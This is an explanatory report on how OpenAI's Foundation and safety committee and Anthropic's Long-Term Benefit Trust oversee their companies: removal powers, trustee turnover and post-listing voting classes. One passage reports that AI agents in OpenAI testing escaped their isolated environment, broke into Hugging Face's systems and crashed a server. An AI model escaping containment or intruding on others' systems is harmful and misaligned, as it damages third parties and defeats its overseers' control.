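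*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 undertakings that the attorneys general obtained in return for not objecting. The most important one requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against profit. Under the company's charter, a director who follows this rule does not breach any duty to investors. This protects directors from lawsuits over safety decisions, but not from losing their seats.

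### Who can remove whom

| Office | Who appoints | Who can remove | Is cause necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of the OpenAI Foundation | Sitting Foundation directors | A majority of Foundation directors | No, unless the Foundation's own rules require it |
| Director of OpenAI Group | The Foundation | The Foundation, at any time | Apparently not |
| Director of OpenAI Group | The Foundation | Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation, within a yearly limit | Apparently not |
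| Member or chair of the safety committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | No, unless the Foundation's own rules require it |

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes from its Class N stock, which lets it appoint every director. Other stockholders can remove directors, but no more than a third of the full board in any 12 months.

The stockholders outside the Foundation can remove a director, but this power is hard to use. Removal takes two-thirds of their votes. If each share carried one vote when the restructuring took effect, these stockholders had 74 percent of all votes, and removing a director took just over 49 percent. Microsoft had 27 percent and the others had only 47 percent, so Microsoft could block any removal. It could easily lose this veto, though. If OpenAI Group issued new shares equal to a little over 7 percent of the existing total and sold them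 to other investors, Microsoft would hold less than the one-third of non-Foundation votes it needed to block a removal.

Even if a vote succeeded, the Foundation would fill the empty seat. The board had seven members in October 2025, so investors could have removed two in a year. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite". Not For Private Gain objects that any such power weakens the Foundation, because investors can use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Although investors cannot take over the board this way, they can remove one or two directors as a warning to the rest. A director who also sits on the Foundation's board would keep that seat, because investors cannot remove anyone from that board.

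Foundation directors depend on one another to keep their seats, as they did in 2023. The California agreement does not give directors or safety committee members fixed terms, guaranteed pay or protection from dismissal without cause. Unless the Foundation has adopted stricter rules of its own, a majority of its board can remove a director or change the committee's membership at any time.

The agreement named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring and requires the chair to stay off OpenAI Group's board, but the Foundation could replace him with any other director who meets that condition. In October 2025 that would have taken five of eight votes, and seven of the eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Directors who also run the business could therefore remove a chair who stopped a major release.

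OpenAI's board is better protected from executives than it was before Altman's dismissal, when executives held three of its six seats. In October 2025 Altman was the only executive on a board of eight, and he would have needed the votes of four other directors to remove any of its members.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. The old board's experience gives this some support. Helen Toner, one of its members, learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and directors who also run the company would probably be better informed.

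But the overlap makes the Foundation's power to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors hard to use. Nearly everyone who would have to decide that the company's board had neglected the mission also sits on that board. Not For Private Gain argues that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if these directors were loyal mainly to the company. California requires directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their separate duties. OpenAI Group's own compliance chief provides the training with outside lawyers.

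Kolter's role balances access to information against independence. He can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees and receives the information its directors regularly share, but he has no vote there and no duty to its investors.

Both states also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY. Each joined both the Foundation's board and the company's. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that their companies are significant customers of OpenAI, and that by September nobody had filled the second Foundation-only seat.

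On September 9 the AI researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, is not currently on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that the board was not looking only for agreeable overseers, but he has no more formal protection than Kolter.

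If Christiano stays off OpenAI Group's board, his appointment meets Delaware's requirement of at least two directors who serve only the Foundation. California's narrower version refers to a "current" Foundation director in addition to the committee's chair, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. OpenAI itself had described an existing director moving to serve only on the Foundation's board.

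### What the committee can order

The safety committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The California agreement also required the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not publicly defined safety and security, so outsiders cannot tell how much the committee is entitled to review.

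The committee has used its powers at least occasionally. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay to a model, that its questions had held up other models, and that there had been no pushback. This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's overseers can slow the company and keep their posts. But nobody has disclosed which models were delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost the company, and cancelling an important product would be a much harder test than a short delay.

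That July, in a more difficult case, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI did not realise that its models were behind the attack until Hugging Face reported it publicly.

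A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the company was still testing the agents internally. The committee's authority also covers model development, but its members can intervene only if someone tells them about a problem. Outsiders do not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

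Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help the committee, whose members all work part-time. Under the state agreements, OpenAI Group must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation may not have asked for much. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". Fixed terms and removal protection would not help a committee that lacks the staff to notice when something has gone wrong.

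### What the states can enforce

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Both attorneys general also keep their general authority over charities. Not For Private Gain interprets this as allowing them, in principle, to intervene if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Both attorneys general receive regular briefings from OpenAI, and OpenAI Group must publish an annual report on its mission.

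Some of the protections still depend heavily on the Foundation's board. The table uses the terms of the California agreement.

| Protection | How it could end | California's role |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group | The Foundation gives up its Class N stock or agrees to weaken it | 21 days' notice of a change of control or of weaker Class N rights |
| The mission in OpenAI Group's charter | The Foundation consents to an amendment | 21 days' notice |
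| The safety committee's approval right | The Foundation and OpenAI Group amend their contract | Receives a copy of any material amendment |
| The safety committee's authority | The Foundation's board changes it | Advance notice, with no set period |
| The agreement itself | Both sides consent in writing | Can refuse |

Under the agreement, the attorney general has a right to notice if the Foundation plans to give up control, which is much weaker than a right to refuse. After receiving complete information, the attorney general would have 21 days to persuade the Foundation's directors or go to court. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock, and the Foundation can veto a sale of the company, a change of mission or new voting stock only while it holds that stock.

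The attorney general would have a stronger case if the Foundation tried to take away the safety committee's power to halt releases. Under the agreement, the committee "will continue to have the authority" to do this, so removing it would arguably be a breach even if the Foundation had given notice. But replacing the committee's members with more compliant directors would not break that promise.

A federal jury ruled against Elon Musk in *Musk v. Altman* on May 18, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The verdict left the Foundation in control and the state agreements in place, and the attorneys general remain the main outsiders who can enforce OpenAI's mission.

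It is uncertain whether they will do so, and Fried and Reiter suspect they may lack the will, means or political influence. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. His claim was too strong even then, since the old board had tried to dismiss the chief executive. Kolter has also since testified that releases were delayed. However, the old board's attempt failed, and the delays may have been minor.

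### Are the directors more constrained than in 2023?

Fried and Reiter argue that investors have hardly any more control over OpenAI's directors than they had in 2023. The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors, and they still control the business, now through their seats on OpenAI Group's board and the Foundation's vetoes. The main legal change is that OpenAI Group's directors now have the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation, which in theory require them to consider investors' interests. But the charter excludes profit from safety decisions, and on other matters no rule sets how much weight each interest should get. A court will accept the directors' decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

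Fried and Reiter argue that this freedom creates "Ben & Jerry's risk", which they define as the risk that overseers will harm investors and also defeat their own mission. In their account, this happened at OpenAI in 2023: the directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman kept his job, and several safety-focused researchers later left to found competitors.

The argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such overseers, including Anthropic, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. WilmerHale's findings also make OpenAI a doubtful example. If the directors did not dismiss Altman over safety, their failure is weak evidence of what happens when overseers act on safety grounds. Fried and Reiter answer that the damage was the same whatever the motive. That is a fair warning to investors, but the damage may have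 come more from poor preparation than from the directors' protection against removal.

Not For Private Gain agrees with much of this legal analysis but argues that the restructuring weakened the nonprofit considerably. Before 2025 the nonprofit managed the business directly, and now it has a veto over safety decisions and the power to choose directors. The two accounts differ mainly over the overlapping boards. Fried and Reiter count OpenAI Group's directors as overseers because they also sit on the Foundation's board, so in their view the overseers still run everything. Not For Private Gain warns that the same people may put their role as company directors first. The law permits them to act in either way, and which they do depends on whom the board appoints.

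Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis soon. The current directors are different people, competitors have caught up, and engineers could again take a blocked project elsewhere. The Foundation's directors also have a reason to favour profit, because they have more money to distribute as OpenAI Group grows richer. If the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, the Foundation will receive additional shares, and Not For Private Gain fears that this could bias the Foundation's safety decisions towards speed. The directors may therefore have about as much formal freedom as their predecessors but be much less likely to use it.

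OpenAI argues that ordinary shares help the company raise money and attract staff, and that the Foundation's stake will give it more to spend on the mission as the company grows. It calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". This is a reasonable case for the Foundation as a charity, but as a safety overseer, the Foundation may have to decide whether to halt a release that much of its own wealth depends on.

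The conflict could get worse if OpenAI goes public, which it may do in 2027. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Nothing in the agreement prevents this, and California's attorney general is elected, so a successor may care less about the agreement. But OpenAI also had strong financial reasons for its 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control, and it dropped that plan after talks with the same two offices.

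## Who has served on Anthropic's trust and board, 2023 to 2026

Nine people have served as trustees of Anthropic's Trust since September 2023, and five of them had left by October 2026. None is known to have been dismissed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, but all five seats were filled for only about the Trust's first three months.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left | Months served by October 2026 | Reason for leaving |
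|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2023 | April 2024 | 7 | Job at the U.S. AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 | End of term |
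| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving | 37 | |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | 16 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 | Job at Anthropic |
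| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving | 3 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving | 0 | |

From April 2024 to June 2025 the Trust had three trustees. During that time it gained the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors, so if decisions needed only a simple majority of trustees, two people could have chosen most of the board.

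Since January 2026, Shah has been the only trustee whom Anthropic chose. The trustees elected the others, but executives had some part in the recruitment. In Anthropic's announcement of Fontaine's appointment, he mentioned conversations with chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, as well as with the Trust.

### How long trustees stay

The central bank economists measured turnover as the number of new governors a year. For a body with several seats, the equivalent is departures divided by seat-years, the number of seats multiplied by the years they existed. The Trust's five seats existed for 37 months between September 2023 and October 2026, or about 15.4 seat-years. With five departures, turnover was 0.32 a year. If every trustee had left after exactly one year and been replaced immediately, it would have been 1.

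This calculation treats empty seats as filled. The trustees served a total of 129 months, so the seats were empty about 30 percent of the time. Counting only time served, there were 0.47 departures per trustee per year.

The five who left had stayed for an average of about 15 months, a little longer than the one-year legal term. Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar left within their first year, while Bahl and Robinson stayed for more than two years. The average leaves out Shah, who has served longest. Dividing all 129 months of service by the five departures gives an expected stay of about 26 months, if the chance of leaving is the same every month. This estimate is very rough because there were so few departures, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 months to more than six years.

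Three of the five departures appear voluntary to outsiders, since a conflict of interest or a new job explains each one. Bahl's and Robinson's departures are harder to classify. Anthropic (2026) announced that the two had "concluded their terms", which could mean that they did not want another year or that their colleagues did not offer them one. Both praised the company's leaders as they left, and Shah and Daniela Amodei praised them in return.

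The Trust had an empty seat before they left, so Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced the same day, could have joined without replacing either of them. This is slight evidence against their colleagues having pushed them out. Twenty-eight months is not a whole number of one-year terms, but their terms may not have started in September, or the two may have stayed on after their terms expired. At most two of the five departures were non-renewals, and there may have been none. The one-year term gave trustees a regular chance to drop a colleague, but most of the early departures happened before a first renewal was due.

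### When the Trust filled its board seats

The Trust was also slow to use its right to elect directors. The table matches directors to seats in the order the seats became available, although the seats are interchangeable.

| Seat | When the Trust gained the right to fill it | When it did so | Director | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | May 2024 | Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | Resigned in May 2026; seat empty |
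| Second | July 2024 | May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | Serving |
| Third | November 2024 | February 2026 | Chris Liddell, former White House official | Serving |
| Fourth | When the board grew to seven seats, by April 2026 at the latest | April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Serving |

When Anthropic announced the appointments of Hastings and Narasimhan, it said the Trust had appointed them. When it announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had elected him. loops infers that the Trust did, because other stockholders had elected all the remaining directors.

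News reports sometimes confuse the right to elect a majority with having elected one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, wrote that the Trust would "eventually" elect a majority, although it had held that right for almost two years. When the Trust gained the right in November 2024, Kreps was the only director it had elected. Hastings brought the number to two of five directors, Liddell to three of six, and Narasimhan to four of seven, a majority. Kreps left the month after Narasimhan joined.

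The Trust's directors therefore held a board majority for only about one of the 23 months from November 2024 to October 2026. If loops is wrong about Liddell, they never held one. No public evidence shows that Anthropic delayed the appointments. The trustees may have found it hard to recruit people without conflicts of interest, or seen no need to hurry while they agreed with management.

Turnover among these directors was low. The Trust's board seats existed for a combined total of at least 93 months, and one director left, a rate of about 0.13 departures per seat per year. But the seats were empty about 40 percent of the time, so for most of this period unfilled seats weakened the Trust more than departures did.

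### What Kreps's empty seat did to the majority

Kreps stepped down in May 2026 after two years. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The Trust had not replaced him by October 7. The vacancy mattered because it left the seven-seat board with three votes on each side, and Dario Amodei could break ties as chief executive unless he had a conflict of interest.

Suppose all the directors attend and the Trust's directors vote together against the other three.

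| Vote | All seven seats filled | Kreps's seat empty |
|---|---|---|
| Management proposes something that the Trust's directors oppose | Fails, 3 to 4 | Passes, 3 to 3 with the chief executive's second vote |
| The Trust's directors propose something that management opposes | Passes, 4 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 3 with the chief executive's second vote |
| The Trust's directors propose to dismiss the chief executive | Passes, 4 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 3 with no second vote |

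In the first two cases, the vacancy gives management the deciding vote. In the third, the chief executive presumably has a conflict of interest and cannot break the tie, but a tied motion fails, so the chief executive keeps the job. The Trust's directors would need support from one of the other three to win any of these votes.

Directors do not have to vote in blocs, and these directors may never have done so. The Trust could also have restored its majority by electing one person, and management would have known this when deciding whether to push a decision through. But trustees need time to agree on a candidate and consult the company, and they could have as little as five days' notice of a sale of control. A rule that let a trustee temporarily fill an empty seat would have closed this gap.

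At OpenAI in 2023, vacancies had the opposite effect and gave Sam Altman's opponents a majority. A vacancy helps whichever group is left with more votes, so a slow replacement is riskiest for overseers who rely on a one-seat majority. Kreps resigned, so protection from dismissal would not have prevented his vacancy.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar became a trustee on January 21, 2026. At the time, he planned to return to Stanford in July. On August 4 Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, and he left the Trust to take the job. He reports to Daniela Amodei and manages the company's relations with governments (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). During his six and a half months as a trustee, the Trust elected Narasimhan and, if loops is right, Liddell. It also chose Bernanke as a trustee less than four weeks before Cuéllar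 left.

Anthropic had obvious reasons to hire Cuéllar, who had served in three presidential administrations and co-led a study that informed SB 53, California's law on the safety practices of large AI developers. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, and it isn't public when he and Anthropic began discussing one.

The problem would exist even if he behaved perfectly. A rule against dismissal stops a company from punishing its overseers that way, but the company can still reward them. Trustees hold no stock in Anthropic so that its profits do not sway them, but this protection is weaker if a trustee can later take a senior job there. Other trustees can also see that such jobs are possible.

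The prospect of a job at the company might influence a trustee more than the threat of dismissal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a seat on the Trust is worth 50 to a trustee and a job at the company is worth 1,000. If opposing management raises the chance of losing the seat by 20 percentage points, the trustee loses 10 on average. If it also lowers the chance of a job offer from 5 percent to 1 percent, the trustee loses another 40. Protection from dismissal removes only the first loss. A permanent ban on working for the company removes the second, and a two-year ban reduces it, since by then the trustee may be less interested in the job or the company may have hired someone else.

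Such a ban would work best if the company also promised not to hire former trustees or pay them as consultants. The ban would make recruitment harder, because people who understand AI policy may not want to rule out working for a major employer, and the Trust already has trouble keeping its seats full. It would not need to cover government jobs like the one Christiano took, since Anthropic cannot offer those. A milder rule would require trustees to tell their colleagues as soon as they discuss a job with the company, and to take no part in decisions until the talks end. That would have allowed Cuéllar's move but shortened the period in which he had a conflict.

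Ties from before an appointment raise a similar question about independence. Until shortly before he became a trustee, Stubbs was the senior adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He remains on the faculty's AI committee. This gives him no financial stake in Anthropic, and his experience as a customer may be useful, but a strict rule on independence might cover the connection.

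### What the trustees are known to have done

In an appeal for hard questions about AI, Anthropic said the Trust had "provided impartial oversight" of its progress on its mission since early in the company's history. Outsiders have little evidence to check this against. The Trust does not have to make public filings, as loops notes, so there is no official record of how often the trustees meet or how they vote.

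The trustees have used their power most clearly in electing directors. They also advise the board and executives on critical decisions, according to Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment, and receive advance notice of some major actions. One example, given in "loops", is the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. Advance notice lets the trustees object through their directors, but no public record shows whether they have ever done so.

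In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that trustees who disagree with a decision have to "go through the effort of removing directors". This is a drastic step for a dispute over a single model, so most of the trustees' influence probably comes from advice.

The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release of its Mythos model. That would be the kind of decision the Trust exists for, but management may already have wanted a limited release. To tell whether the advice changed anything, outsiders would need to know what the company had planned before it heard from the trustees. The U.S. government limited Anthropic much more visibly in 2026, when it temporarily barred the company from selling Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, to foreigners.

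The trustees also contributed a commentary of about two pages to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress. It follows a foreword by Daniela Amodei and chapters on five goals. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, which could give the trustees a regular chance to disagree publicly with management. A separate report by the trustees, with a promise that the company could not edit it, would offer stronger protection.

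There is no publicly known case of the trustees prevailing over management. AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had not publicly demonstrated that the Trust could do something stockholders disliked, and no event since then has demonstrated it. Executives publicly welcomed most of the Trust's appointments. Private persuasion can work well and leave no trace, and trustees may have had little to object to at a company that takes safety seriously. But evidence of resistance can emerge without a public fight. At OpenAI, the chair of the safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Nobody has given a comparable account of Anthropic's trustees.

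### From Paul Christiano to Ben Bernanke

The Trust's size and membership have both changed. Christiano worked on the technical problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and Matheny had long been interested in catastrophic risks from technology. By October 2026, their successors included a former central banker, a national security expert and an astrophysicist.

Critics think the Trust is moving away from its original purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without technical training may have to rely on the company's account of how dangerous a model is, and may not know which questions to ask. Famous trustees can also reassure investors and the public even if they don't improve oversight. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called Bernanke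 a rare institutional heavyweight for a structure that critics still question.

Anthropic explains these appointments by saying that AI now affects much more than technology. Its announcements emphasised Fontaine's knowledge of national security and Bernanke's understanding of how economies react to disruption. Three of the five goals in the *Public Benefit Report* concern democracy, prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits, and these trustees know more about those subjects than most safety researchers. Bernanke is also due to contribute to Anthropic's economic research, which makes him partly an adviser to the company he oversees.

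Trustees with secure careers, such as Bernanke, may also be harder to intimidate than specialists who depend on a small number of AI companies for work. Bernanke ran a central bank whose governors serve 14-year terms so that they can resist political pressure, and his reputation does not depend on a seat on the Trust. If he resigned in protest, investors and politicians would notice. Like Bernanke, Stubbs has no background in AI safety, but he helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence against prevailing opinion.

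Later trustees differ less from the founding group than they may appear to. Christiano was the only technical safety researcher among the founding trustees, and Bahl and Shah ran global health organisations. Cuéllar, who joined later, had already worked on AI regulation. But no technical safety researcher has served on the Trust since April 2024, although Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise.

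The trustees do not approve models, so they may need good judgement about people more than technical skill. The same question of judgement or technical skill applies to the directors they elect, who are closer to those decisions. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell in October 2026. Narasimhan has relevant experience of testing products before release, having overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, but neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher. The Trust had room for both public standing and technical knowledge, because it still had an empty trustee seat after Stubbs joined.

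## Anthropic's removal and override rules since its stock market listing

Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026, after selling shares to the public at $83 each. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company rewrote its voting rules to prepare for the listing. The Trust still elects most of the board, but the co-founders now have a majority of the votes on nearly everything else, and employees can settle a dispute over one of the Trust's directors. These changes make the Trust safer from outside investors but more vulnerable to executives with employees' support.

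Anthropic also published the Trust Agreement, one of two documents that loops had asked for. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) counts 33 exhibits to the October 26 registration statement, including the agreements behind the Trust and the founders' voting company. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called the Voting Agreement, the other document loops had asked for. Private investors' voting agreements usually end when a company goes public.

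### What each class of stock votes on

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The table combines the cover page of Anthropic's registration statement with details from Rijo, Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), and *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes a TechCrunch report.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? | When it ends |
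|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9% of the total while Class F exists | Yes | No end date |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law gives it a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the board's seats | No | No end date |
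| F | The co-founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No | When fewer than three co-founders have remained for 90 days, or by the founders' choice after ten years |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters, including disputes over one Class T director | No | The holder loses it on joining a competitor |

General matters are those that go to all stockholders, such as shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' 50.1 percent and the Trust's four of seven seats should not be added together, because they are shares of different things.

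Outside investors lost the board seat they controlled in the change. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and investors with voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders now control all three seats through their special share. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote.

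### The founders' voting company

The only Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told a reporter it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The founders' share keeps 50.1 percent of the general votes however much new stock Anthropic issues.

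A majority of the continuing members decides how to vote the share. That takes four of seven members, or three if the membership fell to five. If only three members remained, two people could direct more than half of Anthropic's general votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings, so one family could control those votes if both were among the last three.

If the members cannot reach a majority, the founders' votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six divide three against three over a candidate for the board. If Class A holders favour the candidate by 60 to 40, the founders' 50.1 percent is split the same way, and the candidate wins with 60 percent of the total. Public stockholders, whose votes normally cannot change the result, would then decide the election. Seven members cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless somebody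 abstains, so deadlock becomes more likely once a founder has left.

The founders also own Class A stock, so both factions in a deadlock would still vote their own shares. Dario Amodei would have more votes than his own shares carry, because two charities have granted the chief executive irrevocable proxies to vote their stock. A deadlock would not affect the Trust's seats, but it would give investors control of the other three, so the founders have a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

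Founder control has no compulsory end date. According to 凤凰网, the founders may choose to give it up ten years after the listing. Otherwise it ends only when five of the seven founders have left, which could take decades.

The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder owns about 1.4 percent, and the seven together own about 10 percent. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they do, they will own about 2 percent of the company and still have at least half of the general votes. Their share of the votes may be larger if other charities grant proxies like the two that Dario Amodei already holds.

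### Who chooses and removes trustees

The listing seems to have changed little for the trustees. 凤凰网 confirms that they still fill vacancies in their own ranks, and Anthropic says their terms last one year. The founders' 50.1 percent gives them no vote on trustees, because stockholders do not choose trustees.

Neither 凤凰网 nor KSL, which carries Reuters' account of the filing, mentions any grounds on which a trustee can lose the seat mid-term. This matters less than it would with a longer term, because colleagues can decline to renew a trustee's term after one year.

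Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees, which could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Only Neil Buddy Shah remains from the first group, which weakens that doubt somewhat, but he chairs the Trust and has had a vote on every successor.

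### Who can remove the Trust's directors

The Trust can generally elect the four Class T directors and remove them without cause. This is by far its most important power, since it has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

Different rules apply to one of the four, the designated director. When the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes the designated director without cause, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote. 凤凰网 does not explain who decides which director is the designated one. If the trustees could move the label between directors, they could easily avoid the rule.

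Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which can contest the Trust's decisions. Nasdaq normally bars executives from such committees but exempts a "controlled company". KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. The Trust's own power therefore allows Anthropic to put her on the committee. She also chairs the board and, as a co-founder, has a say over the special share that elects three directors.

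The founders may also be able to remove Class T directors for cause. Delaware law gives that power to the stockholders as a whole, and the founders' 50.1 percent could be enough to use it unless Anthropic's certificate provides otherwise. If the director went to court, the founders would need to prove serious misconduct, and the Trust could elect a replacement after the removal, so this power would be of little use against a Trust determined to resist.

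### A disputed removal, step by step

Suppose the trustees come to believe that the designated director sides with management whenever safety conflicts with a release date. All seven board seats are full. The Trust's other three directors want more testing of a new model, and the three directors whom the founders elected want to release it. The designated director's vote gives management a 4–3 majority.

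The trustees vote to remove the director. Because they allege no misconduct, the nominating committee can review the decision, and the director leaves if the committee approves. Daniela Amodei might not be able to block the removal alone, since a committee normally acts by majority, but she would be voting on whether to remove a director who had supported management's position.

If the committee refuses, the employees vote with their Class E stock, which the co-founders do not hold. If the employees support the committee, the director stays and management keeps its majority. If they support the trustees, the director is removed, but this does not yet settle the dispute in the trustees' favor.

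The Trust must now nominate a successor, and the committee can refuse that person too and call another employee vote. The board is split three against three until the Trust fills the seat.

| Stage | Votes to delay the model | Votes to release it |
|---|---|---|
| The designated director sides with management | 3 | 4 |
| The employees back the removal and the seat is empty | 3 | 3 |
| The committee or the employees accept the Trust's nominee | 4 | 3 |

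In the second row, a tie stops the release if management needs the board's approval, but lets it through if management can go ahead unless the board objects. Before the listing, the chief executive could break ties in most matters, and if that rule survives, management wins either way. The Trust might therefore have to win two employee votes before it could impose a delay, and by then the release date might have passed.

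Waiting for the director's term to end would not help much, because the committee can also contest the nomination of a successor. The Trust could remove any of its other three directors without asking the committee, but those three already agree with the Trust.

Suppose the same director has secretly passed the company's plans to a competitor. The trustees can remove the director for cause, and neither the committee nor the employees have a say. The director could challenge the removal in a Delaware court, which would have to decide whether the accusation was true and serious enough to justify removal. A disagreement about how much testing a model needs is unlikely to count as cause. Trustees might be tempted to search for misconduct to avoid an employee vote, but they would then risk an embarrassing defeat in court.

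Something like a for-cause rule protects a director from the Trust, which is the safety overseer. Such rules usually protect overseers from the people they oversee. The designated director's seat is the most secure of the four, and would be most secure when executives and staff are both satisfied.

A reasonable argument for this is that five trustees who choose one another could otherwise replace a majority of the board in a day. A check on one seat still lets them choose three directors but makes it harder for them to take over the whole company. The committee would be a more convincing judge of the trustees' conduct, though, if it excluded executives.

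### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

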